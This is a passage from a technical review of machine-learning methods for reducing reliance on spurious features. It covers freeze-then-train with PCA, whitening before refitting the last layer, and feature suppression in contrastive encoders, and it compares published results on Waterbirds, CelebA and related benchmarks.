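Finally, the scores can't be compared with those published elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports worst-group accuracies for ERM of 70.7% on Waterbirds and 44.9% on CelebA under the usual conditions. Ye and colleagues report 95.0% for ERM on both datasets before adding noise. The refitted last layer, the use of two groups instead of four, and the reduced version of CelebA all help explain the gap. With two groups, a classifier that correctly identifies 97% of landbirds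 but only 79% of waterbirds still scores 93% on Waterbirds.

The changes also affect how the methods rank. In the standard comparison, JTT reaches 79.7% on CelebA, 35 points above ERM. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues without added noise, it scores slightly below ERM. Refitting the last layer probably explains much of this, since it gives ERM many of the benefits that JTT was designed to provide.

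No other research group appears to have published its own tests of freeze-then-train since 2023, so the accuracy figures all come from the team that proposed it. Hill and colleagues cite the paper but examine other retraining methods.

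## Whether the highest-variance features are the useful ones

PCA is a sensible first stage only if the core feature is among the directions it keeps. The guarantee for freeze-then-train assumes that the core signal lies within the directions of highest variance. For an image dataset, the property that determines the label must therefore account for more of the variation in the encoder's output than most other properties do. With 512 frozen features, it must rank among the top 512.

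The highest-variance features can miss a small object in front of varied scenery. A ResNet-50 computes its features at 49 positions in a seven-by-seven grid, then averages each feature over the grid. Suppose that a bird covers two of these positions, and that one feature is +1 there for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and zero everywhere else. After averaging, the feature is ±0.04, with a variance of about 0.0017. A property of the scenery that is just as strong and fills the other 47 positions has a variance of 0.92, about 550 times as much. Even a scenery property only a twentieth as strong would outrank the bird. If the scenery varies in 512 such ways, from the colour of the water to the density of the trees, PCA uses every frozen feature for scenery. The frozen features can then help only by letting the classifier subtract the scenery from the features that ERM trains, which fails if those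 features don't encode the bird.

Pretraining counteracts this problem. ImageNet pictures are labelled by the object they show, so training on them favours features that respond to objects strongly enough to survive the averaging. It doesn't do the same for features that respond to faint signs of disease on a medical scan.

### Cutting the features to 64 dimensions

The main evidence that the highest-variance features are the useful ones comes from an experiment on how many features the last layer needs. Ye and colleagues trained networks by freeze-then-train, used PCA to reduce the resulting features to fewer dimensions, and refitted the last layer on those. With 64 dimensions, worst-group accuracy averaged over the noise settings was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 94.5% with all 2,048 features. About 3% of the dimensions were enough, and refitting on them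 was 3.9 times as fast.

This shows that the useful directions have high variance after training, but freeze-then-train relies on them having high variance before training. Training on labels tends to increase the variance of features that predict the labels, because the last layer needs them to separate the classes. Three quarters of the features had been trained on labels, and the rest had already gone through PCA once. A direct test would cut the original ImageNet features to 512 or 64 dimensions and refit the last layer only on those. The experiment with $p = 1$ is close to this test, but its PCA step discards nothing.

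### High-variance directions in raw images

Two studies have tested the idea on pixels instead of encoder features, with apparently opposite results. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, projected images from TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, onto some of their principal directions and trained a small network on the result. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. The top directions did better on images without backgrounds, where the directions that vary most also separate the classes well. Backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution all weakened this match.

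Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* that the top principal directions were usually the most predictive, but the others were still informative. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network given only the last band of directions reached 20% accuracy, twice that of random guessing.

Ramesh and colleagues compared bands with equal numbers of principal directions, while Balestriero and LeCun chose their subspaces by share of variance. This difference matters a great deal because a few directions hold most of the variance. In CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues count five directions for 90% of the variance, which leaves 3,067 for the other 10%. A bottom subspace chosen by variance can therefore contain far more directions than the top one. Freeze-then-train keeps a fixed number of directions, so the comparison by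 number is more relevant to it, and that comparison supports keeping the top ones.

Neither study separated core features from shortcuts. A network that did well on the top directions of Waterbirds might simply be recognising water.

### Why a shortcut can have the larger variance

In a trained encoder, the variance of a feature depends partly on how easy the feature is to compute. In the experiments of *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned an easy and a hard feature of the same input, and the easy one dominated the variance of their internal representations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy one still dominated. *Representation biases* (2025) offers a further reason for this gap: a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which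 spreads the feature's variance over many directions. An encoder may therefore learn a complicated core feature well but give it too little variance for PCA to keep.

Holstege and colleagues take up the link between simplicity and variance, and argue that it makes the last layer favour shortcuts. They measure how far a classifier with weights $w$ relies on high-variance directions by the ratio

$$\frac{w^\top C w}{w^\top w}$$

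where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The ratio is largest when $w$ points along the first principal component, and they call a classifier simpler when its ratio is higher.

Their argument starts from the maximum-margin classifier. Of all the linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, this is the one with the smallest squared weights. Gradient descent tends towards it when a linear classifier can fit all the labels, and so does logistic regression as its penalty on squared weights approaches zero. Written for whitened features $z_i$, it solves

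$$\min_v \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, v^\top z_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the original variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ the weight on it. A fixed penalty on squared weights involves the same division by $\lambda_k$. Suppose that the core feature is ±1 and the shortcut is ±5, and that either one separates the classes. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to give a score of 1, at a cost of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.2, at a cost of 0.04.

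Whitening makes every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1, which removes this discount. The classifier then minimises $w^\top C w$, the variance of its scores, and its best possible solution gives every example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of exactly 1. A shortcut alone can't achieve this, because it gives the exceptions the wrong sign.

### Whitening on synthetic data

To illustrate the effect, Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with one core feature, one shortcut and up to thousands of pure noise features. The core feature is the label plus a little noise. The shortcut is five times as large and matches the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the shortcut for most examples and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions, which doesn't help on new examples. With whitening, accuracy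 on the worst group was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and well above that of ordinary regression when there were more. Without the adjustment to the estimated variances, whitening did poorly when there were about as many noise features as training examples.

They also prove that when the noise features outnumber the examples and both numbers grow, the whitened maximum-margin classifier's weights on the core feature and the shortcut approach those of a least-squares regression of the label on these two features. The classifier's reliance on the shortcut still depends on how well the shortcut predicts the label, but no longer on the shortcut's size. The theorem assumes that both features are equally noisy, though the step that gives the regression weights doesn't need this assumption. The table applies that step to a noisier core feature, with the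 shortcut's noise variance fixed at 0.01 before scaling, and lists the weights for features of equal size.

| Noise variance of the core feature | Weight on core | Weight on shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The first row matches the experiment. In the last row, the whitened classifier would get most of the exceptions wrong. Ye and colleagues describe this difficulty, and whitening does not reduce it as long as the classifier learns from biased data.

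### Whitening on the benchmarks

In the main benchmark test, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, then fitted a new last layer to the same biased training data. They balanced the classes but used no group labels to fit the layer or choose the penalty. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues gained 18 points by refitting on balanced images, but they needed group labels. Whitening also beat standardising, the simpler rescaling that DFR normally uses, by 23.6 points, so standardising alone must have lowered accuracy by about ten points.

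The improvement on CelebA was also statistically significant, but the difference on MultiNLI was not. The whitened classifier for MultiNLI relied on lower-variance directions but was no more accurate on the worst group. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature and that the task may need them. They acknowledge that their method assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones. Results were similar for an image encoder pretrained without labels (DINO), except that standardising worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

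They also added whitening to DFR, automatic feature reweighting and NeuronTune, which all fit the last layer on held-out data. NeuronTune first removes features that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. The table gives the effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy.

| Last layer fitted by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on training data | 13.5 points higher | higher | no significant change |
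| DFR | higher | no significant change | no significant change |
| Automatic feature reweighting | higher | no significant change | no significant change |
| NeuronTune | higher only than with standardising | no significant change | 0.8 points lower |

Holstege and colleagues attribute the missing gains to the methods, which already reduce reliance on high-variance directions on the other datasets. The amount of data may also matter. Their held-out set for Waterbirds is as unbalanced as the training set and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so DFR fits a classifier with 2,048 features to balanced draws of 52 images. With so few images, the penalty strongly influences the classifier, and whitening changes what it penalises. Ye and colleagues used a held-out set with 133 waterbirds on land, enough for draws of over 500 images, and whitening might help less there. On CelebA, where a draw has 728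 images, whitening made no significant difference to DFR.

### Keeping a direction and weighting it

PCA determines which directions the last layer can use, while whitening changes how readily the last layer uses each one. For PCA, Ye and colleagues assume that the core feature is among the first 512 directions. For whitening, Holstege and colleagues expect the shortcut to have more variance than the core feature. Both can be true, for example if the background is the third direction and the bird is the fortieth. PCA then keeps both, and whitening the 512 components removes the last layer's bias toward the background.

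The views conflict when the core feature ranks below the cut-off, because PCA then discards it and later weighting can't recover it. On the benchmarks, the whitened classifiers relied on directions with much smaller variance than the ordinary classifiers did. But the ratio Holstege and colleagues report is an average, and a low value could come from the fortieth direction as easily as from the thousandth. The 64-dimension result suggests that the useful directions rank fairly high, at least after training on labels has shaped the features.

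Whitening also matters less in freeze-then-train than in the main test of Holstege and colleagues, who trained the last layer on data in which the shortcut still predicted the label. Freeze-then-train refits the last layer on data in which the shortcut should no longer predict the label, so using the shortcut would do little to improve the fit, however large the shortcut's variance.

Suppressing the high-variance shortcut directions altogether would be riskier than reweighting them. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested a penalty, applied while the encoder trains, on

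$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z\cdot w_{\text{spur}})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{total}}(z)}$$

which is the share of the features' variance that lies along an estimated shortcut direction $w_{\text{spur}}$. In a single run on CelebA, the penalty hurt worst-group accuracy, apparently because the same direction also carried information about hair colour.

### Measuring the match on a given dataset

Whether the top directions suit a task depends on how well they line up with the directions the task needs. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for features from contrastive learning. Balestriero and LeCun propose a score for this match that needs no network training:

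$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\|Y^\top Y P_k\|_F^2}{\|Y^\top Y\|_F^2}$$

Each column of $Y$ marks the class of one image, so $Y^\top Y$ has a 1 for every pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair. The columns of $P_k$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where each column of $X$ describes one image, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The score rises with $k$ and reaches 1 when the top $k$ directions capture the whole class structure. (With two equal classes, both matrices should be centred first, or the overall average alone accounts for half the score.)

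To adapt the score to this problem, $X$ should hold the pretrained encoder's features instead of pixels, and the images should come from a set in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. In the Waterbirds training set, where the scenery predicts bird type, directions that capture only the scenery would score highly for bird type. Computing the score for both the core feature and the shortcut would then show which has the higher variance.

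| Result | PCA as a first stage | Whitening before refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise early, the shortcut's first | keeps the core feature | likely to help if the shortcut still predicts the label |
| The core feature's score rises first | keeps the core feature | little reason to expect a gain |
| The core feature's score rises only after the cut-off | discards the core feature | may help, but only on features that PCA has not cut |

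The score becomes unreliable when $k$ approaches the number of images, because that many directions can fit any labels. A safer version refits the last layer on the top $k$ components and measures worst-group accuracy on separate images. This applies the 64-dimension experiment of Ye and colleagues to the encoder before training, and it would take one PCA and a few logistic regressions. It requires images for which the shortcut is known. Someone without them can still whiten the features, but can't tell beforehand whether the task will behave like Waterbirds or like MultiNLI.

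## When learning without labels picks up the shortcut itself

PCA works only on an encoder that already computes useful features. Without one, Ye and colleagues suggest learning the frozen features by contrastive training. Misleading labels can't influence these features, but the encoder may still represent the shortcut and miss the core feature, because the background of a picture is often easier to match between two altered copies than the bird.

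### Contrastive losses

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping it and distorting its colours. During training, a small extra network called the projection head transforms the encoder's features before the loss compares them. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

The contrastive loss from the first section is a version of InfoNCE. For a copy $x$, its partner $x^+$ and $m$ copies $x_i^-$ of other images, known as negatives, it can be rewritten as

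$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^m e^{(u_i-u_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

Here $u_+=f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ is the similarity to the partner, $u_i=f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$ is the similarity to a negative, $f$ is the output of the projection head, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The task amounts to picking the partner out of $m+1$ candidates. With very many negatives, the average loss is, apart from constants,

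$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term is zero when both copies get the same output. The second is smallest when the outputs spread evenly over the sphere. Neither term depends on which property of the image the encoder uses to do this.

SimSiam uses no negatives. It passes one copy through the encoder and a small predictor network $q$, and minimises $-\cos\big(q(f(x)),\,f(x^+)\big)$ while treating $f(x^+)$ as a constant. In practice, the predictor and the fixed target keep the encoder from giving every image the same output, which would also minimise this loss. SimSiam doesn't need large batches, which makes it convenient for small datasets.

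For both methods, a salient feature is one that survives the alterations and is easy to match. SimCLR also needs the feature to distinguish one image from another. The particular pattern of waves or trees would do this, but the presence of water alone would not, since many pictures contain water. An encoder that represents such patterns will usually also distinguish water from land.

The choice of how to alter the images is the main way to control what the encoder learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour and learn little about the object. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) notes that, for this reason, SimCLR's features are much worse without colour distortion.

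Alterations can also remove shortcuts that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. In networks trained on ImageNet labels, a combination of colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to these traces. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained with the same alterations, is among the least sensitive of the large encoders. Blurring works here because the traces are fine detail, but no routine alteration removes a background, such as the lake behind a bird, while keeping the object in front of it.

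### How an easy feature can satisfy the loss

**Feature suppression** occurs when an encoder represents some of the features that would solve its training task and ignores the others. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of the encoder's outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes.

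An encoder can provably minimise the InfoNCE loss while suppressing all but one of an image's features. Suppose that the features are independent, that each is spread evenly over a sphere, and that the alterations used to make two copies of each image leave them all intact. An encoder that outputs only the first feature gives both copies the same output, and its outputs cover the sphere evenly, so both terms of the loss are as small as they can be. An encoder that outputs only the second feature does just as well. More training or a better optimiser can't fix this, because both encoders already reach the minimum loss.

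In practice, encoders tend to learn the easier feature. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that vary in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture. In a second test, on photographs overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit, encoders with lower loss recognised the digit better and the photographed object worse. A low contrastive loss is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder has learned the core feature.

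Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by placing two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept one at 20 by 20 pixels, enlarged the other, and measured how well a linear classifier could recognise a digit of the smaller size from the encoder's features.

| Side of the larger digit (pixels) | Area relative to the small digit | Accuracy on the small digit, SimCLR | Accuracy on the small digit, trained with labels |
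|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 6.25 | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 9 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 16 | 20.3 | 99.0 |

An untrained network scores about 17% on the small digit, so at the larger sizes SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it. Accuracy on the large digit stayed near 99%. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 delayed the drop in accuracy on the small digit but didn't prevent it. A small bird in front of a wide landscape presents a similar problem.

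The team placed the digits at random, so the large digit did not indicate what the small one was. ERM relies on a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label, but a contrastive encoder can lose the core feature even when the two features are unrelated.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random binary number to each image and left it unaltered in both copies. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning anything useful about handwritten digits, because the encoder could reduce its loss by reading the number instead of the picture. In a batch of 1,024 images, each copy has 2,046 negatives, so an encoder that gives every image the same output has a loss of $\log 2047 \approx 7.6$. If each image carries a ten-bit number, an encoder that reads only the number cannot distinguish an image's other copy from about two negatives that happen to share the number.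 At a low temperature, its loss is about $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so using the picture as well can reduce the loss by only 1.1 more. Each further bit halves the number of accidental matches, and the batch would have to double to restore it. The same bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

Making the matching task harder changes which features the encoder learns. When Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature or chose negatives that resembled the image, the encoders became better at shape and texture but worse at colour. A second proof explains this tradeoff by showing that any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses features shared by the image, its partner and all the negatives, since those features can't help to find the partner.

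Implicit feature modification is designed to avoid the tradeoff. It moves the partner's output away from the image's output by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and moves the negatives' outputs towards it, which weakens whatever features the encoder currently uses to tell the partner from the negatives. The formula subtracts $\varepsilon$ from $u_+$ and adds it to each $u_i$. Training minimises the average of the modified and ordinary losses, which encourages the encoder to keep the old features and learn new ones. Accuracy rose for colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

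Feature suppression remains a problem. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes it to the loss term that spreads the outputs evenly. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, describes a fix that draws an example's negatives from its own cluster of similar examples. If the members of a cluster share a background, this method should discourage the encoder from matching by background. But if they share a species, Robinson and colleagues' second proof suggests the method would discourage the encoder from learning the species.

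### Alterations that hide the bird

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, tested whether the usual alterations harm the core feature more than the shortcut. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and three other datasets. MetaShift has cats and dogs, with an indoor or outdoor background as the shortcut. Spurious CIFAR-10 has coloured lines drawn across the photographs, and their colour usually matches the class. Coloured MNIST has handwritten digits in two classes, with the digit's colour as the shortcut.

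For each pair of groups, the team trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to tell the groups apart, then measured its error on altered images. A high error suggests that the alterations often erase the difference between the groups. They report these error rates for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Same shortcut, different class | Same class, different shortcut | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
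| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |

On all four datasets, the alterations hide the class more often than the shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, one crop may show a duck on a lake and the other only the lake. Training the encoder to give both crops the same output teaches it to ignore the duck.

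The error rates also include mistakes that the classifier would make on unaltered images, because the team doesn't subtract them. Birds are harder to tell apart than backgrounds, so part of the gap on Waterbirds probably doesn't come from the alterations.

Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the consequences in a model with two classes, two shortcut values and four groups of equal size. They define the connection between two images as the probability that altering one original image produces both. Let $w_{\text{both}}$ be the connection between images that share class and shortcut, $w_{\text{shortcut}}$ between those that share only the shortcut, $w_{\text{class}}$ between those that share only the class, and $w_{\text{neither}}$ between those that share neither. The model uses a loss related to InfoNCE, $\|A-FF^\top\|_F^2$, where $A$ holds all the connections and each row of $F$ holds the features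 of one image. At its minimum, the encoder has a shortcut feature and a class feature whose squared sizes are proportional to

$$\text{shortcut: } w_{\text{both}}+w_{\text{shortcut}}-w_{\text{class}}-w_{\text{neither}}$$
$$\text{class: } w_{\text{both}}+w_{\text{class}}-w_{\text{shortcut}}-w_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose the four connections are in the ratio 1 : 0.25 : 0.11 : 0.08. The squared size of the shortcut feature is then 1.06 and that of the class feature is 0.78, so the shortcut feature is about 17% larger. The groups are equal in size, so the difference comes entirely from the alterations.

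Like PCA, this loss keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix that have the largest eigenvalues, but it ranks directions by how well the alterations preserve them rather than by variance. The team concludes that a maximum-margin last layer would rely on the larger shortcut feature. Yet the encoder in the model keeps both features, and the shortcut can't separate the classes in balanced labelled data, so refitting the last layer on such data should recover the class. The model can explain a failure after balanced refitting only if the encoder has too few dimensions to include the class feature, just as PCA discards a core feature that ranks below the cut-off.

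### Encoders trained from scratch

Hamidieh and colleagues then trained SimSiam encoders from random weights on each biased training set, and refitted the last layer on balanced labelled data. They also reran the self-supervised stage on training sets they had rebalanced by matching the group proportions to those of the validation set, discarding images until all groups were as small as the smallest, or repeating images until all were as large as the largest. The table gives accuracy after refitting.

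| Dataset | Average, original data | Worst group, original data | Worst group, matched to validation | Worst group, images discarded | Worst group, images repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.9 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds | 50.7 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| MetaShift | 55.8 | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 82.1 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 |

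Rebalancing helped a little in some cases and did serious harm in others. This fits the digit experiments, in which an encoder suppressed a feature even though the data had no misleading correlation. Group sizes affect how strongly background and bird are correlated in the data, but a crop can still cut out the bird.

The Waterbirds result needs careful interpretation because the average accuracy is also close to chance. The encoder had learned almost nothing useful about the birds. Discarding images until the groups were equal left only 224 of the 4,795 and made no difference to the score.

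The encoder's own features evidently contained the background but hardly any of the bird. When the team repeated the pairwise test with these features, the error was 44.9% for different birds on the same background and only 9.4% for the same type of bird on different backgrounds. On CelebA, the two errors were much closer, at 18.9% and 15.7%.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, are more hopeful about changing the composition of the training data. They treat each batch as a small classification task in which one copy of an image serves as the label for the other. An irrelevant factor such as style can help with this task if it is correlated with particular images. Their method fits a model of the hidden factors, estimates how strongly these factors depend on the image that serves as the label, and assembles batches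 in which this dependence is close to zero. They prove that an encoder trained on such batches has the lowest worst-case loss over a range of possible conditions.

The proof assumes that the altered copy still contains enough information to recover both the image's content and the irrelevant factor. A crop that removes the bird breaks this assumption, even if the batches are chosen more carefully. Measurements by Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that this happens often.

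### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues propose a repair called LateTVG, which changes the encoder instead of the images. It works as follows:

1. Make a second version of the encoder in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero.
2. Pass one altered copy of each image through the full encoder and the other through the pruned version.
3. Train the full encoder to give the two copies similar features.
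4. Prune the updated encoder again and repeat, then keep the unpruned encoder at the end.

The idea relies on earlier findings that pruning a supervised network hurts its performance most on rare examples. If that holds here, the two versions will disagree most on the rare groups, which then contribute more to the loss. The method needs no group labels during training, although the team used worst-group accuracy to choose the pruning settings.

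The table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting. The fourth column averages over the five best pruning settings, and the last column is for an encoder of the same design trained from scratch on labels.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, five best settings | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 41.1 |
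| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 79.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 94.9 |

Some figures for the best setting are doubtful because the paper's average accuracies (54.8% on Waterbirds, 70.1% on MetaShift and 80.6% on coloured MNIST) are below the worst-group accuracies in the table. A single encoder's average accuracy can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy, so the two sets of figures must come from different settings or contain errors. The averages over five settings don't have this problem, and they show clear gains on CelebA, MetaShift and spurious CIFAR-10, a small gain on Waterbirds and a loss on coloured MNIST.

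It is also uncertain whether pruning works by removing the shortcut. On Waterbirds, pruning raised the error in telling backgrounds apart from 9.4% to 13.5%, but the error for birds barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. The team also tested the method on ImageNet classes for which networks rely heavily on the surroundings. With the strongest pruning, accuracy fell by about 11 points on the original images and by 11 to 13 points on images with the object covered up. If pruning had mainly removed information about the surroundings from the encoder, accuracy should have fallen much more on the covered images.

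### Sampling slowly learned images more often

A contrastive encoder learns some images more slowly than others. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to find images that don't follow a spurious correlation. The paper reports the difference on corrupted CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has its own type of image damage, such as blur or frost. In one version, 95% of the training images have the damage that matches their class and the rest have a random type. During SimCLR training, the encoder's representations of two augmented copies of an image became similar sooner when the damage matched the class, although the encoder never saw the class labels.

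Their method, LA-SSL, samples the slow images more often:

1. After a warm-up period, measure the similarity between the outputs for two altered copies of each image, and average it over recent passes through the data to get a learning speed $s_i$.
2. Choose a threshold $s^*$ near the low end, for example the value that 10% of the images fall below.
3. Give each image the weight $\max\big(0,\; s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\big)$ and sample images in proportion to their weights.
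4. Update the weights every few passes.

With a threshold of 0.6 and $\gamma = 10$, the value used in the experiments, an image with a speed of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.6 and one with a speed of 0.65 gets 0.1. Any image with a speed above 0.66 gets zero, so training leaves it out until its weight rises.

Zhu and colleagues fitted the last layer on the biased training data, so their results are not comparable with those of Hamidieh and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on a test set in which the type of damage doesn't indicate the class.

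| Training images with matching damage | SimCLR | LA-SSL |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| 98% | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 31.6 |
| 99.5% | 23.0 | 24.2 |

The gains are consistent but small compared with the damage the shortcut does. In the 95% setting, Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification reached at most 45.4%. LA-SSL also improved three other self-supervised methods, including SimSiam.

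(The team also claims an advantage over JTT, but the JTT scores they list rise as the shortcut gets stronger, so the list is probably in reverse order. Read the other way round, LA-SSL leads at three of the four levels and is half a point behind at 99.5%.)

On CelebA, the share of blond men that the classifier identified rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. The test set has 180 blond men, so the classifier identified three more. On chest X-rays of patients over 90, the share of healthy patients it identified rose from 31.6% to 34.8%.

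An image may be slow to learn without being an exception to the shortcut. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that removing difficult examples improves contrastive encoders on several standard datasets, which seems to conflict with LA-SSL, which samples slow images more often. The study doesn't concern shortcuts, and its difficult examples are images that resemble those of other classes. In a dataset that contains both such images and exceptions, LA-SSL's sampling could help the small groups but make the features worse overall.

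LA-SSL also spread the variance of the features more evenly across directions, whereas a stronger shortcut had concentrated it in a few. Holstege and colleagues even out the variance by whitening the features after training, which can only rescale what the encoder has learned. LA-SSL acts during training, when the encoder can still learn the core feature.

### How much of this applies to freeze-then-train

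The encoders in these experiments started from random weights, and most trained on small datasets. On Waterbirds, the encoder that Hamidieh and colleagues trained from scratch with labels also did poorly, reaching only 41.1% on the worst group after refitting. The main problem there is too little data. A SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet without labels reached 79.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA with a refitted last layer.

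Freeze-then-train begins with an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, whose refitted features already do well on Waterbirds. PCA then selects among those features without altering any images, so a crop that hides the bird cannot affect the selection. In the main experiments, only a quarter of the final features are frozen. If the frozen features all describe the background, the other three quarters can still be trained on the labels to describe the bird.

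This defence doesn't apply to tasks that have no good pretrained encoder. On MetaShift and spurious CIFAR-10, training from scratch on labels gave worst-group accuracies about 40 points higher than SimSiam did. The self-supervised encoders evidently missed core features that could be learned from the labelled data. The same problem probably arises with medical images. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) addresses shortcuts in microscopy, and *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) addresses feature suppression in diagnosing leukaemia from blood smears.

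Anyone who wants to freeze self-supervised features can first check them with the pairwise test of Hamidieh and colleagues. It requires a small set of images whose class and shortcut are known. Two linear classifiers are trained on the encoder's features, one to predict the class among images with the same shortcut and the other to predict the shortcut among images of the same class. Errors like those on Waterbirds, 44.9% for the class and 9.4% for the shortcut, would mean that there is hardly any core feature to preserve.

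## Frozen encoders, staged fine-tuning and generative models

Freeze-then-train freezes some features so that training on labels can't change them, then trains the rest. The simplest alternative freezes the whole encoder and trains only a last layer. Another fits the last layer first and then trains the whole network. Generative methods learn to model the images themselves, and labels influence that learning to different degrees.

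| Method | Where labels enter | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Linear last layer on a frozen encoder | last layer only | the whole encoder |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | both steps | the encoder, during the first step only |
| Chroma-VAE | both stages | the generative model, during the second stage |
| Generative classifier | throughout training | nothing |
| Freeze-then-train | after the label-free choice of features | the chosen features |

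### Freezing the whole encoder

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, compared three ways of training an encoder on biased data: self-supervised learning, autoencoding (learning to reconstruct the input) and ordinary supervised learning. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear last layer on a small labelled set from the shifted distribution.

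Two of their datasets are synthetic: a version of Dominoes with photographs of cars and planes, and a set of images of coloured shapes. Two are real: Camelyon17, for finding tumours in tissue scans from different hospitals, and FMoW, for identifying buildings and land use in satellite images. The team also made versions of the real datasets in which the hospital or region is perfectly correlated with the label in training. The table gives accuracy on the core feature, averaged over the methods of each type. The FMoW figures are for the worst region.

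| Dataset | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph, perfect match | 86.1 | 79.9 | 51.5 |
| Coloured shapes, perfect match | 82.7 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17, original | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Camelyon17, perfect match | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| FMoW, original | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| FMoW, perfect match | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

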